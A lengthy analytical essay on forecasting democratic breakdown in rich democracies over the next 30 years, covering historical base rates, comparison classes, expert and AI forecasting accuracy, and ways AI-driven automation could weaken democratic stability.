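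Income still predicts democratic survival well if one treats it as changing the odds. In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) analysed 5,563 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1920 and 2019. They estimated that an electoral democracy has a 60% chance of surviving for 20 years if its income is $5,000, 75% if it is $10,000 and 97% if it is $20,000. These odds are compatible with a case like Turkey or Hungary, but not with several more in quick succession.

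#### Erosion and breakdown

Poland and the United States remained electoral democracies while their institutions weakened, but researchers disagree about how often erosion leads to breakdown. Brownlee and Miao found that democracy broke down in only eight of the 30 countries that backslid substantially between 2000 and 2019. *How democracies prevail* (2021), the study by Boese and colleagues that von Knebel cites, found that nearly four in five finished episodes of erosion since 1900 ended in breakdown.

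The results differ partly because the two studies count different cases. Boese and colleagues leave out the 12 episodes that were still under way, including the American one, while Brownlee and Miao can count a country as a survivor even if it was still declining when their data ended. A country whose government has damaged institutions for a few years may therefore count as a survivor in one study and be missing from the other. The two teams also define backsliding differently and cover different periods.

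In Boese and colleagues' data, about 2.2% of democracies not already in decline began an episode of decline each year. If wealth protects only against the start of an episode, as they found, it may not help the United States much now. But few rich democracies have been through such an episode, so the study had little chance to detect whether wealth helps democracies survive once decline has begun. The overall failure rate also does not apply directly to the United States, which has strong courts and long experience of democracy, both of which predicted survival.

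A long history of democracy may protect a country less against takeovers by elected leaders than against coups. Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) found that new democracies eventually became much safer from coups, but not from takeovers by incumbents. Treisman found some evidence that democratic experience protects against both, though it was often statistically weak. Coups have become rarer, so incumbents now cause a larger share of breakdowns. Forethought's slower route to authoritarian rule also involves an elected leader, and coup statistics are a poor guide to how common such takeovers will be.

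#### Treisman's later views

The journal version of Treisman's paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), keeps his conclusion about the United States but slightly softens his conclusion about the rest of the world. He had called alarm about a global slide into autocracy "exaggerated" in 2021, but called it "premature" in the 2023 version.

He sounded less certain in a later interview, during Donald Trump's second term. Gultasli, in *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, quotes him as saying that "we have to reserve judgment" on the United States, meaning that no one yet knows whether American democracy will defeat the challenge or suffer a gradual, long-term loss of quality. He was troubled by how little Congress had resisted but saw considerable resistance elsewhere. He also said that no indicator can reliably distinguish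 a temporary downturn from a lasting one while it is happening, and that people who announced the end of democracy in earlier downturns were wrong.

His uncertainty is about erosion, so it does not contradict his low estimates of breakdown. But those estimates are out of date, because his model also takes into account how democratic a country already is, and the American score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fell by 0.10 in 2025. The model implies that this fall multiplies the hazard by about 3.6, which would raise the American hazard from 0.07% to about 0.25% a year if nothing else changed. By this rough calculation, one bad year can change the forecast more than decades of economic growth, since doubling a country's income reduces its hazard by only about a fifth.

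### Why zero failures does not mean zero risk

A risk can be real even if the record shows no failures, especially if the record is short. If rich democracies had a true breakdown risk of 0.3% a year, and each year were independent, the chance of seeing no breakdowns in Przeworski's 1,000 country-years would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, which is low but not astonishing.

When no breakdowns have been observed, statisticians can still find the highest annual hazard reasonably compatible with the evidence. The chance of no breakdowns in *n* independent country-years at hazard *h* is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *h* gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/*n*. With 1,000 country-years and no breakdowns, the bound is 0.3% a year.

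But country-years are not independent. In the spring of 1940, German invasions ended democracy in Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France within about three months. Treisman leaves foreign occupations out of his limits for income and age. This is sensible for studying how democracies fail from within, but it removes the clearest case of one cause ending several well-established democracies at once. Rich democracies since 1945 have shared alliances, trade and long periods of growth, and they could lose some of these advantages together. They are also adopting AI at about the same time, often from the same few companies.

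Przeworski's 35 democracies spent an average of about 29 years above his threshold. If they were independent, the upper bound on the risk of breakdown over 29 years would be about 8%. If their shared circumstances made them only as informative as 10 independent democracies, the bound would be about 26%, or 1% a year. Nobody knows how many independent democracies they are equivalent to, so the evidence is consistent with a fairly wide range of risks.

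*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, written during the 2020 election campaign, applies similar reasoning to democracies more than 50 years old. These democracies had gone 1,076 country-years without a breakdown, which on a slightly stricter test puts the upper bound on the risk of breakdown at 0.34% a year. Because the years are not independent, the paper suggests an annual risk of 0.2% to 1%. It also criticises Przeworski's estimate that there is a one in 1.8 million chance of an American side rejecting an election result. A sample of perhaps a hundred democracies cannot support a number that small, even if the event is very unlikely.

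### The risk over 30 years

The difference between a 0.2% and a 1% annual risk of breakdown becomes large over a few decades. At 0.2%, a democracy has a 99.8% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving 30 years is 0.998^30, or 94%, which leaves a 6% chance of breakdown. At 1% a year, the chance of breakdown over 30 years is 26%.

AI could change the hazard during that time. The table shows what would happen if AI had no effect for ten years and then tripled or halved the hazard for the remaining 20.

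| Hazard at the start | No change | Tripled after year ten | Halved after year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 6% | 13% | 4% |
| 1% a year | 26% | 51% | 18% |

Both the tripling and the halving are assumptions. No country has automated most of its work, so there is no data on what happens to a democracy afterwards. The table is useful mainly because it separates two sources of disagreement. Someone who expects a 6% risk and someone who expects 51% may disagree about AI, about how stable rich democracies were to begin with, or about both.

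Changes this large have happened for reasons other than AI. Brownlee and Miao estimate that the annual risk of democratic breakdown was about two percentage points higher between the world wars than in later periods, which would triple the risk for a democracy that ordinarily faces 1%. The interwar years combined a depression, fascist movements and, in many countries, very new democratic institutions, so they show that such a change is possible but not that AI would cause one.

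Economic growth from AI would lower the hazard of democratic breakdown, but probably not by enough to offset a tripling. On Treisman's estimates, income would have to rise about sixfold to reduce the hazard by two-thirds on Polity's definition, and nearly 30-fold on V-Dem's. These figures extrapolate well beyond the incomes of most countries in the model's data. They also hold only if income from AI protects democracy as well as earlier income did.

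A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will raise the annual risk of breakdown can average the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a one-in-three chance that the annual risk triples and a two-in-three chance that it doesn't change, the 30-year risk is about 8% for a democracy that starts at 0.2% a year and 34% for one that starts at 1%. The forecast risk for a very stable democracy therefore stays low even if the forecaster believes fairly strongly that AI is dangerous for democracy.

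### Democracy as a two-century exception

All these estimates compare democracies with other democracies, most of them from the past hundred years. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) compares the present with the whole history of states. States first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and almost all of them were dictatorships until about 200 years ago. On this view, dictatorship is the normal form of government, and the spread of democracy is a recent trend that could reverse.

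Many trends have reversed after a century or two. Several Greek city-states were near-democracies for about two centuries before democracy there died out. Witch-hunting spread rapidly in Europe in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends lasted much longer, including the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states. Garfinkel also argues that automation would reduce citizens' bargaining power, which gives a specific reason why democracy might be one of the trends that reverse.

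He initially gave about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in a proper democracy in a thousand years than in 2021, assuming that at least a million people still existed and largely governed themselves. After reading comments on the essay, he lowered the figure to 65% and called it "mostly made-up".

Garfinkel's argument is weakest where it moves from trends in general to democracy. As one reader pointed out, he does not count how many trends that lasted two centuries continued for much longer. His examples show that reversal is common enough to take seriously, but not whether it happens 20% or 80% of the time. Trends also differ in what sustains them. Witch-hunting did not make the countries that practised it richer or stronger, whereas democracies have mostly prospered.

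Another reader questioned why the comparison should begin with the first states. Many anthropologists believe that hunter-gatherers often made decisions by consensus and resisted would-be rulers. If so, dictatorship may be the exception in human history, which is far longer than the 5,000 years since the first states. Other researchers think early societies were more unequal than this, so the longer record doesn't clearly show whether dictatorship is the exception or the norm. If the comparison begins much later, with the first industrial countries, democracy looks normal.

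Garfinkel's forecast and Treisman's are compatible, though they appear to conflict. If the decline of democracy were equally likely to begin in any year, a four-in-five chance over a thousand years would mean about 0.16% a year, or 5% over 30 years. A 65% chance would mean about 3% over 30 years. Conversely, Treisman's V-Dem estimate of 0.07% a year would give the United States about an even chance of at least one breakdown in a thousand years. The two events are different, since Garfinkel's forecast covers the whole world, while Treisman's estimate is for a breakdown in one country, which could later become democratic again.

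Garfinkel's argument and Treisman's figures conflict only if the danger to democracy falls mostly within the next few decades. Garfinkel cites a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to match people at all tasks within about a century and a half. AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote, so the conditions he worries about could arrive within the 30 years to which Treisman's figures might otherwise apply.

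### Choosing the comparison class

A forecast depends more on the comparison class, the group of past cases treated as comparable, than on the arithmetic. The broadest class in common use is all democracies. Diamond (2020) divided the years from 1976 to 2019 into four 11-year periods and found that 14% of democracies failed in the first, under 11% in each of the next two, and 18% in the last. That last figure is equivalent to about 1.8% a year.

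The table applies several classes to the same 30 years, assuming that the hazard stays constant.

| Comparison class | Annual hazard | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All democracies, at the 2009–19 rate (Diamond) | 1.8% | 42% |
| Electoral democracies with an income of $10,000 (Brownlee and Miao) | 1.4% | 35% |
| Electoral democracies with an income of $20,000 (Brownlee and Miao) | 0.15% | 4% |
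| United States before 2025 (Treisman, V-Dem definition) | 0.07% | 2% |
| United States with its 2025 score (same model) | About 0.25% | 7% |

The class of all democracies is too broad for estimating Canada's risk, because it gives Canada the same risk as Mali. But a very narrow class can have too few cases to estimate a failure rate. The United States, for example, is the only very rich, very old democracy whose V-Dem score has recently fallen so fast. To have enough cases, forecasters have to ignore some differences between countries, and they can defend ignoring one by showing that it had little effect on breakdowns in the past.

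Treisman used data up to 1999 to estimate a model based only on countries' income and the capacity of their governments, then used it to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. On Polity's definition, it predicted 22 failures, which matched the actual number. On V-Dem's definition, it predicted 19, but there were 40. Adding growth and each country's democratic history raised that prediction to 46. Income is therefore a good basis for a comparison class, but it is not enough by itself, at least on V-Dem's measure.

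Some scholars would rely less on such models and more on a country's own history. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that historically grounded approaches would have drawn attention to the risk of backsliding in Western democracies, particularly the United States. The models also depend on a historical judgment about when American democracy began. Polity's data date it back more than two centuries, while V-Dem counts it from 1921, after women gained the vote. Some scholars date it from the 1970s, after the civil rights movement. Treisman argues that his conclusion would hold even with the latest date, since 50 years is still longer than most failed democracies lasted.

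A good comparison class also has to stay comparable throughout the forecast period. Until now, a country with a high average income has usually had a large middle class, educated workers and a government that taxed them. AI could raise average income while weakening all three. An American income of $150,000 per person might then be a much weaker sign of stability than $90,000 was in 2025.

Wealth usually protects democracy, but researchers already make an exception for oil wealth. Brownlee and Miao exclude income from oil and minerals when they estimate the protective effect, and Kaufman says the rule does not apply to countries whose wealth comes mainly from petroleum. If income from AI worked like oil income, researchers would have to exclude it too. A highly automated country could then be very rich and still belong to a group of countries where democracy is much more likely to break down.

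For roughly the next ten years, established rich democracies are the most defensible reference class for a country like Canada or Germany, because their governments still depend on workers and few of the conditions behind the historical record have changed. The United States needs a higher estimate because its democracy has already begun to decline. For forecasts to the 2050s, it makes sense to give some weight to a reference class with a higher annual risk of breakdown. Putting 70% of the weight on an annual risk of 0.2% and 30% on an annual risk of 1% gives a 30-year risk of about 12%. These weights are a matter of judgement, but evidence could change them. If governments began to replace taxes on wages with income from AI, for example, the historical record would deserve less weight.

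## How far ahead political change can be predicted

Nobody can check a forecast about democracy in the 2050s for another 30 years, but researchers now know the results of many shorter political forecasts and of a few that looked 25 years ahead. Those results give some idea of how much to trust longer-range forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events she calls 20% likely occur. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well she distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

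Suppose two of ten countries lose their democracy. One forecaster gave all ten a 20% risk. She scores 0.64 on each of the two and 0.04 on each of the other eight, for an average of 0.16. A second forecaster gave 50% to four countries, including the two that failed, and 0% to the other six. He scores 0.25 on each of the four and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.10.

Perfect calibration doesn't distinguish a forecaster who knows only the base rate from one who also knows something about particular countries, so researchers usually ask whether a forecaster can beat the base rate.

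### Two years ahead

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, built one of the best-known models of political crises. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) compared 117 outbreaks of civil war, democratic collapse and similar crises with stable countries in the same region and year. The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Partial democracies split between uncompromising factions were the regimes most at risk. Adding income, inequality or oil exports did not improve the forecasts, perhaps because the other variables already captured much of their effect.

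The team tested the model by simulating forecasts for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only the data available beforehand. Of the 21 crises in those years, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years earlier. But another 233 placements in that fifth were not followed by a crisis two years later, so only about 7% of the model's warnings were right. That is still four times the base rate of 1.7%, and in some of the false alarms a crisis did occur, but later than forecast. The team estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth had a crisis within five years. When the lead time was extended from two years to four, accuracy on the matched cases fell from just over 80% to 75%.

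The model is much less useful for rich democracies. It classed every OECD member as a full democracy, so it could hardly distinguish between them. It also counted a shift towards authoritarian rule only if a country fell at least six points on the Polity scale within three years, which excludes most gradual shifts.

*Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004* summarises a later re-examination of the model, which found that its performance had dropped significantly and that the Arab uprisings of 2011 were only part of the reason. The causes of instability also seem to have changed.

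V-Dem has forecast whether countries will fall at least one step on its four-step scale of regimes within two years. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) introduced the project in *Varieties of Forecasts*. It averages the forecasts of three machine-learning models and uses more than 400 variables for 169 countries. According to V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, about 4% of countries decline in this way in a typical two-year period. In tests on 2010–19, the models gave a country that declined a higher risk than one that didn't about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this accuracy probably comes from identifying countries that are already just above a cut-off between steps.

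### From one year to 25

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), mostly about the next one to five years. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic performance. Accuracy fell for events further into the future. But the experts did better than random guessing, which popular accounts of the book often leave out.

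The newer study scores some of the forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated which of about 20 countries or groups would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score for always forecasting the actual frequency of the events, which nobody could have known in advance.

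| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Some political forecasts can beat base rates even over 25 years. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Over that period, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the nuclear declarations that happened, but only 37% to the border changes that happened.

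The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and all the nuclear successes came from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further analysis of the data, attributes the high accuracy to both easy questions and unusually good forecasters. Whether a country is a democracy also changes slowly, so forecasters may be able to say decades ahead which democracies are most at risk, but estimating the size of the risk would be harder. The forecasters could only choose probabilities in steps of ten points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Over five years, annual risks of 0.2% and 1% both round down to zero on that scale, so forecasters can tell them apart only over longer periods.

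People also tend to underestimate how risk accumulates. An event with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 41% chance over 25 years. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would imply. Even people who are worried about democracy in 2031 may therefore underestimate the risk by 2051.

#### Pessimism about American democracy

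Political scientists have overestimated the likelihood of bad events over short periods. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics that monitors American democracy, regularly asks colleagues how likely such events are, including deadly violence over an election result. Little checked 69 of these events in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*. The experts gave them an average probability of 45%, but 22% happened.

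Individual forecasts had an average squared error of 0.20, calculated like a Brier score. Forecasting 22% for every event would have scored 0.17, the same as the median forecast. Correcting the median for past pessimism improved its score to 0.10, though the correction seems to come from the same events it was tested on. The experts were better at ranking events by likelihood. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 at 75% or above.

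In October 2024, the experts gave a set of events an average probability of 44%, but only 11% of them happened. The events were connected, since a decisive election result can prevent several kinds of dispute at once. One mistake may therefore have lowered the experts' scores on many questions.

### Why breakdowns take people by surprise

Breakdowns in rich democracies are so rare that forecasters get little feedback. At an annual risk of 0.2%, we would expect an average of 0.7 breakdowns among 35 democracies in ten years. At 1%, we would expect 3.5. Forecasters could need a decade or more to learn which figure was closer, and someone who always put the risk at zero would meanwhile have an excellent Brier score. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear war. Their specialists thought it less likely than others did and so scored better, but a single war would have reversed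 the ranking.

The causes of democratic breakdown also interact. The Depression devastated both Germany and the United States, but democracy ended only in Germany, where it was newer and had powerful enemies on the right and left. A model that adds up separate risks can miss combinations like this, and too few democracies have broken down to estimate the effect of every combination.

People may also hide what they think, which Kuran calls preference falsification. His paper *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his account, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join. If ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, the first person protests alone, because 10% is not enough for anyone else. But if one of the people at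 20% becomes slightly angrier and will join at 10%, there are two protesters. That is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

An observer would have seen almost no difference between the two societies beforehand. Even the participants could not foresee the revolution. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, 76% of East Germans said it had completely surprised them.

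Kuran was explaining the fall of dictatorships. In a democracy, polls and elections reveal much more of what voters think, but politicians and officials can still hide their views. A legislator may privately oppose a president's power grab and speak out only if 20 colleagues do so first. Small differences in how many colleagues each legislator waits for could decide whether a legislature resists or gives in, and no index of democracy measures those numbers.

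Forecasts can change what happens, too. V-Dem hopes aid agencies and policymakers will use its risk estimates. If a warning leads them to send election observers who prevent a stolen election, the warning will look like a false alarm. A prediction of breakdown could also help cause one if it leads judges and officials to decide resistance is pointless.

### How AI could make past data misleading

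Every statistical forecast depends on the relationships in past data continuing. The Task Force's model lost accuracy after 2004, long before AI could have had much to do with it. AI could change those relationships even more. For example, infant mortality probably predicts instability because it reflects how well a country is governed and how its people live. If cheap AI medicine halved infant mortality everywhere, the model's predicted risk of instability would fall for many countries, even if their politics had not changed.

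Researchers can re-estimate a model every year, as V-Dem does in its tests, but this corrects the model only after enough democracies have failed under the new conditions. This is less of a problem for two-year forecasts, because if AI harms democracy by weakening the press or courts, some of the damage should show up in V-Dem's variables before a country changes category. To forecast 30 years ahead, researchers must also predict the variables and judge whether they will still mean the same thing.

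### Existing forecasts

Few published forecasts quantify AI's effect on democracy. The most direct comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). LEAP asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia are authoritarian now. Some questions assumed rapid progress, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

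Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) has more detailed forecasts for the United States, though its questions do not mention AI. It also reports predictions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform.

| Forecasters and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies by 2040 | Median of about two |
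| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | About a 25% chance of four or more; 5% for five or more |
| 568 political scientists, July 2026 | Which description will best fit the United States in 2032? | Free and fair elections with strong checks on power, 24%; with moderate checks, 41%; unfair elections and weak checks, 27%; leaders who can't be voted out, 8% (means) |
| The same political scientists | Rating of US democracy in 2032, from 0 to 100 (60 in July 2026) | 72 if a Democrat wins in 2028; 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins; 49 if a Republican with it wins (means) |
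| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | How the political scientists will rate US democracy at the end of 2026 | 51 from people; 56 from each of two AI systems |

LEAP's 25% is high. If the same ten economies stay at the top, it is the chance that at least two of the eight democracies among them become authoritarian. The average risk across the eight must then be at least 6% by 2040, or nearly 0.5% a year. Treisman's model put the American risk at 0.07% before 2025, for a milder event. LEAP uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which classes countries as authoritarian only if they score 4 or less out of 10. The 2024 edition still classed Hungary as a flawed democracy. Several of the eight could therefore stop being electoral democracies without counting towards LEAP's total.

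The political scientists give a 35% chance that American elections will be unfair or meaningless in 2032. This is high compared with any historical base rate, but 42% of them think it is already the case, whereas V-Dem still classifies the country as an electoral democracy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the present. The political scientists have also been too pessimistic in the past, which is a reason to lower the figure.

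The expert panels' track records don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions they answered in 2022 that had been resolved by mid-2025.

Metaculus and Bright Line Watch also run an index of specific threats, the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025). It averages forecasters' estimates of the chance of 39 events in a two-year period, such as criminal charges against journalists under the Espionage Act. By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch counted for 2025–26 had happened. Events like these are easy to check, but someone has to choose which to include, and one reader objected that the list left out questions that would make the Trump administration look better or the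 Biden administration look worse. Averaging also gives a minor abuse the same weight as a blocked election.

Other surveys record worries without probabilities. In Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, foreign policy experts named democratic backsliding among their top concerns about AI by 2035. Their answers can't be scored as forecasts, because someone can reasonably worry about a 2% risk or a 60% risk.

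#### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

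In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters on a different test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison used human forecasts from 2024. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's tournament, where AI systems did similarly well against people forecasting at the same time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that it could not.

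No modern AI system has a forecasting record spanning ten or 25 years. Researchers could ask one to "forecast" the 1990s, but its training data may include what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore treats claims based on such tests as unreliable. For now, AI forecasters are most useful for cheaply updating forecasts on hundreds of short-term questions as news arrives.

### Breaking the forecast into parts

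Two people can give the same probability for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. Another thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving, but only a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it does. Both therefore put the chance that North Korea survives and gets nuclear weapons at 18%. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first forecaster had misjudged the regime's stability and the second its weapons programme, which nobody could have seen from the 18% alone.

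The same method works for AI and democracy. The following probabilities are invented, and concern one rich democracy over the 30 years to 2056.

1. By 2045, AI does most of the work that people are paid for today: 50%.
2. If so, the government comes to depend little on taxing people's pay: 40%.
3. If both happen, an elected leader tries to stay in power by unfair means: 30%.
4. If all three happen, the attempt succeeds and the country stops being an electoral democracy by 2056: 40%.

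Multiplying the four gives 2.4%, which is the risk from only one route. The country could also break down for reasons unrelated to AI, which at a 0.2% annual hazard adds a 6% risk. AI surveillance and automated officials might also help a leader entrench himself even if most people kept their jobs. If that adds 3%, and the three routes are independent, the total is about 11%. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* similarly forecasts four kinds of breakdown separately.

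People can easily underestimate the probability of the later steps because they tend to picture the country as it is today. By step four, the government no longer needs most citizens' taxes and may have automated much of its police force. If a leader is then 50% likely to try and 70% likely to succeed, the overall probability is 7%, almost three times the first estimate.

Adding more steps to a forecast can make the final probability too low, because few people give any step a probability close to 100%, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain. Two extra steps at 80% each would reduce an estimate of 2.4% to 1.5%, even though the scenario might be the same.

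A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the four probabilities could be as low as 30, 20, 15 and 20%, or as high as 70, 60, 50 and 70%, multiplying them gives a result between 0.2% and 15%. The result would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. This is unlikely if the errors are unrelated, but quite possible if the forecaster has misjudged how capable AI will become, since that affects all four.

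### Early indicators

Forecasters can also decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Open Philanthropy notes that imprecise wording makes many old long-range forecasts hard to score, and "AI will undermine democracy" would have the same problem. An indicator needs a source and a threshold. Some sources supply a threshold, as V-Dem does with its cut-off, but otherwise choosing one is a matter of judgement.

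| Indicator | Threshold | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue from taxing wages, after inflation | Down 20% in five years while total revenue holds steady | Raises the risk from lost bargaining power |
| V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index | A cumulative fall of more than 0.1, V-Dem's cut-off for an episode | Raises the risk of breakdown by any route |
| Armed machines in domestic policing | First law or order allowing their use against crowds without a human decision for each use of force | Raises the risk that security forces cannot refuse |
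| National elections | An incumbent government loses and leaves office on time after either of the first two thresholds has been crossed | Lowers the risk |

The United States fell by about 0.1 on V-Dem's index in 2025 alone, so the second indicator is already near or past its threshold there. The Task Force had 233 false alarms, so one warning should usually change a forecast only moderately. Two warnings from different parts of the table would deserve more weight, unless the same event caused both.

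Forecasters should also write down how much each indicator would change their estimate. Someone who now puts the 30-year risk at 12% might commit to raising it to 20% if wage-tax revenue crossed its threshold, and to lowering it to 8% if that revenue was still growing in 2040 even though AI did most paid work. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought should agree on such bets in advance, because otherwise each side can explain away almost any result.
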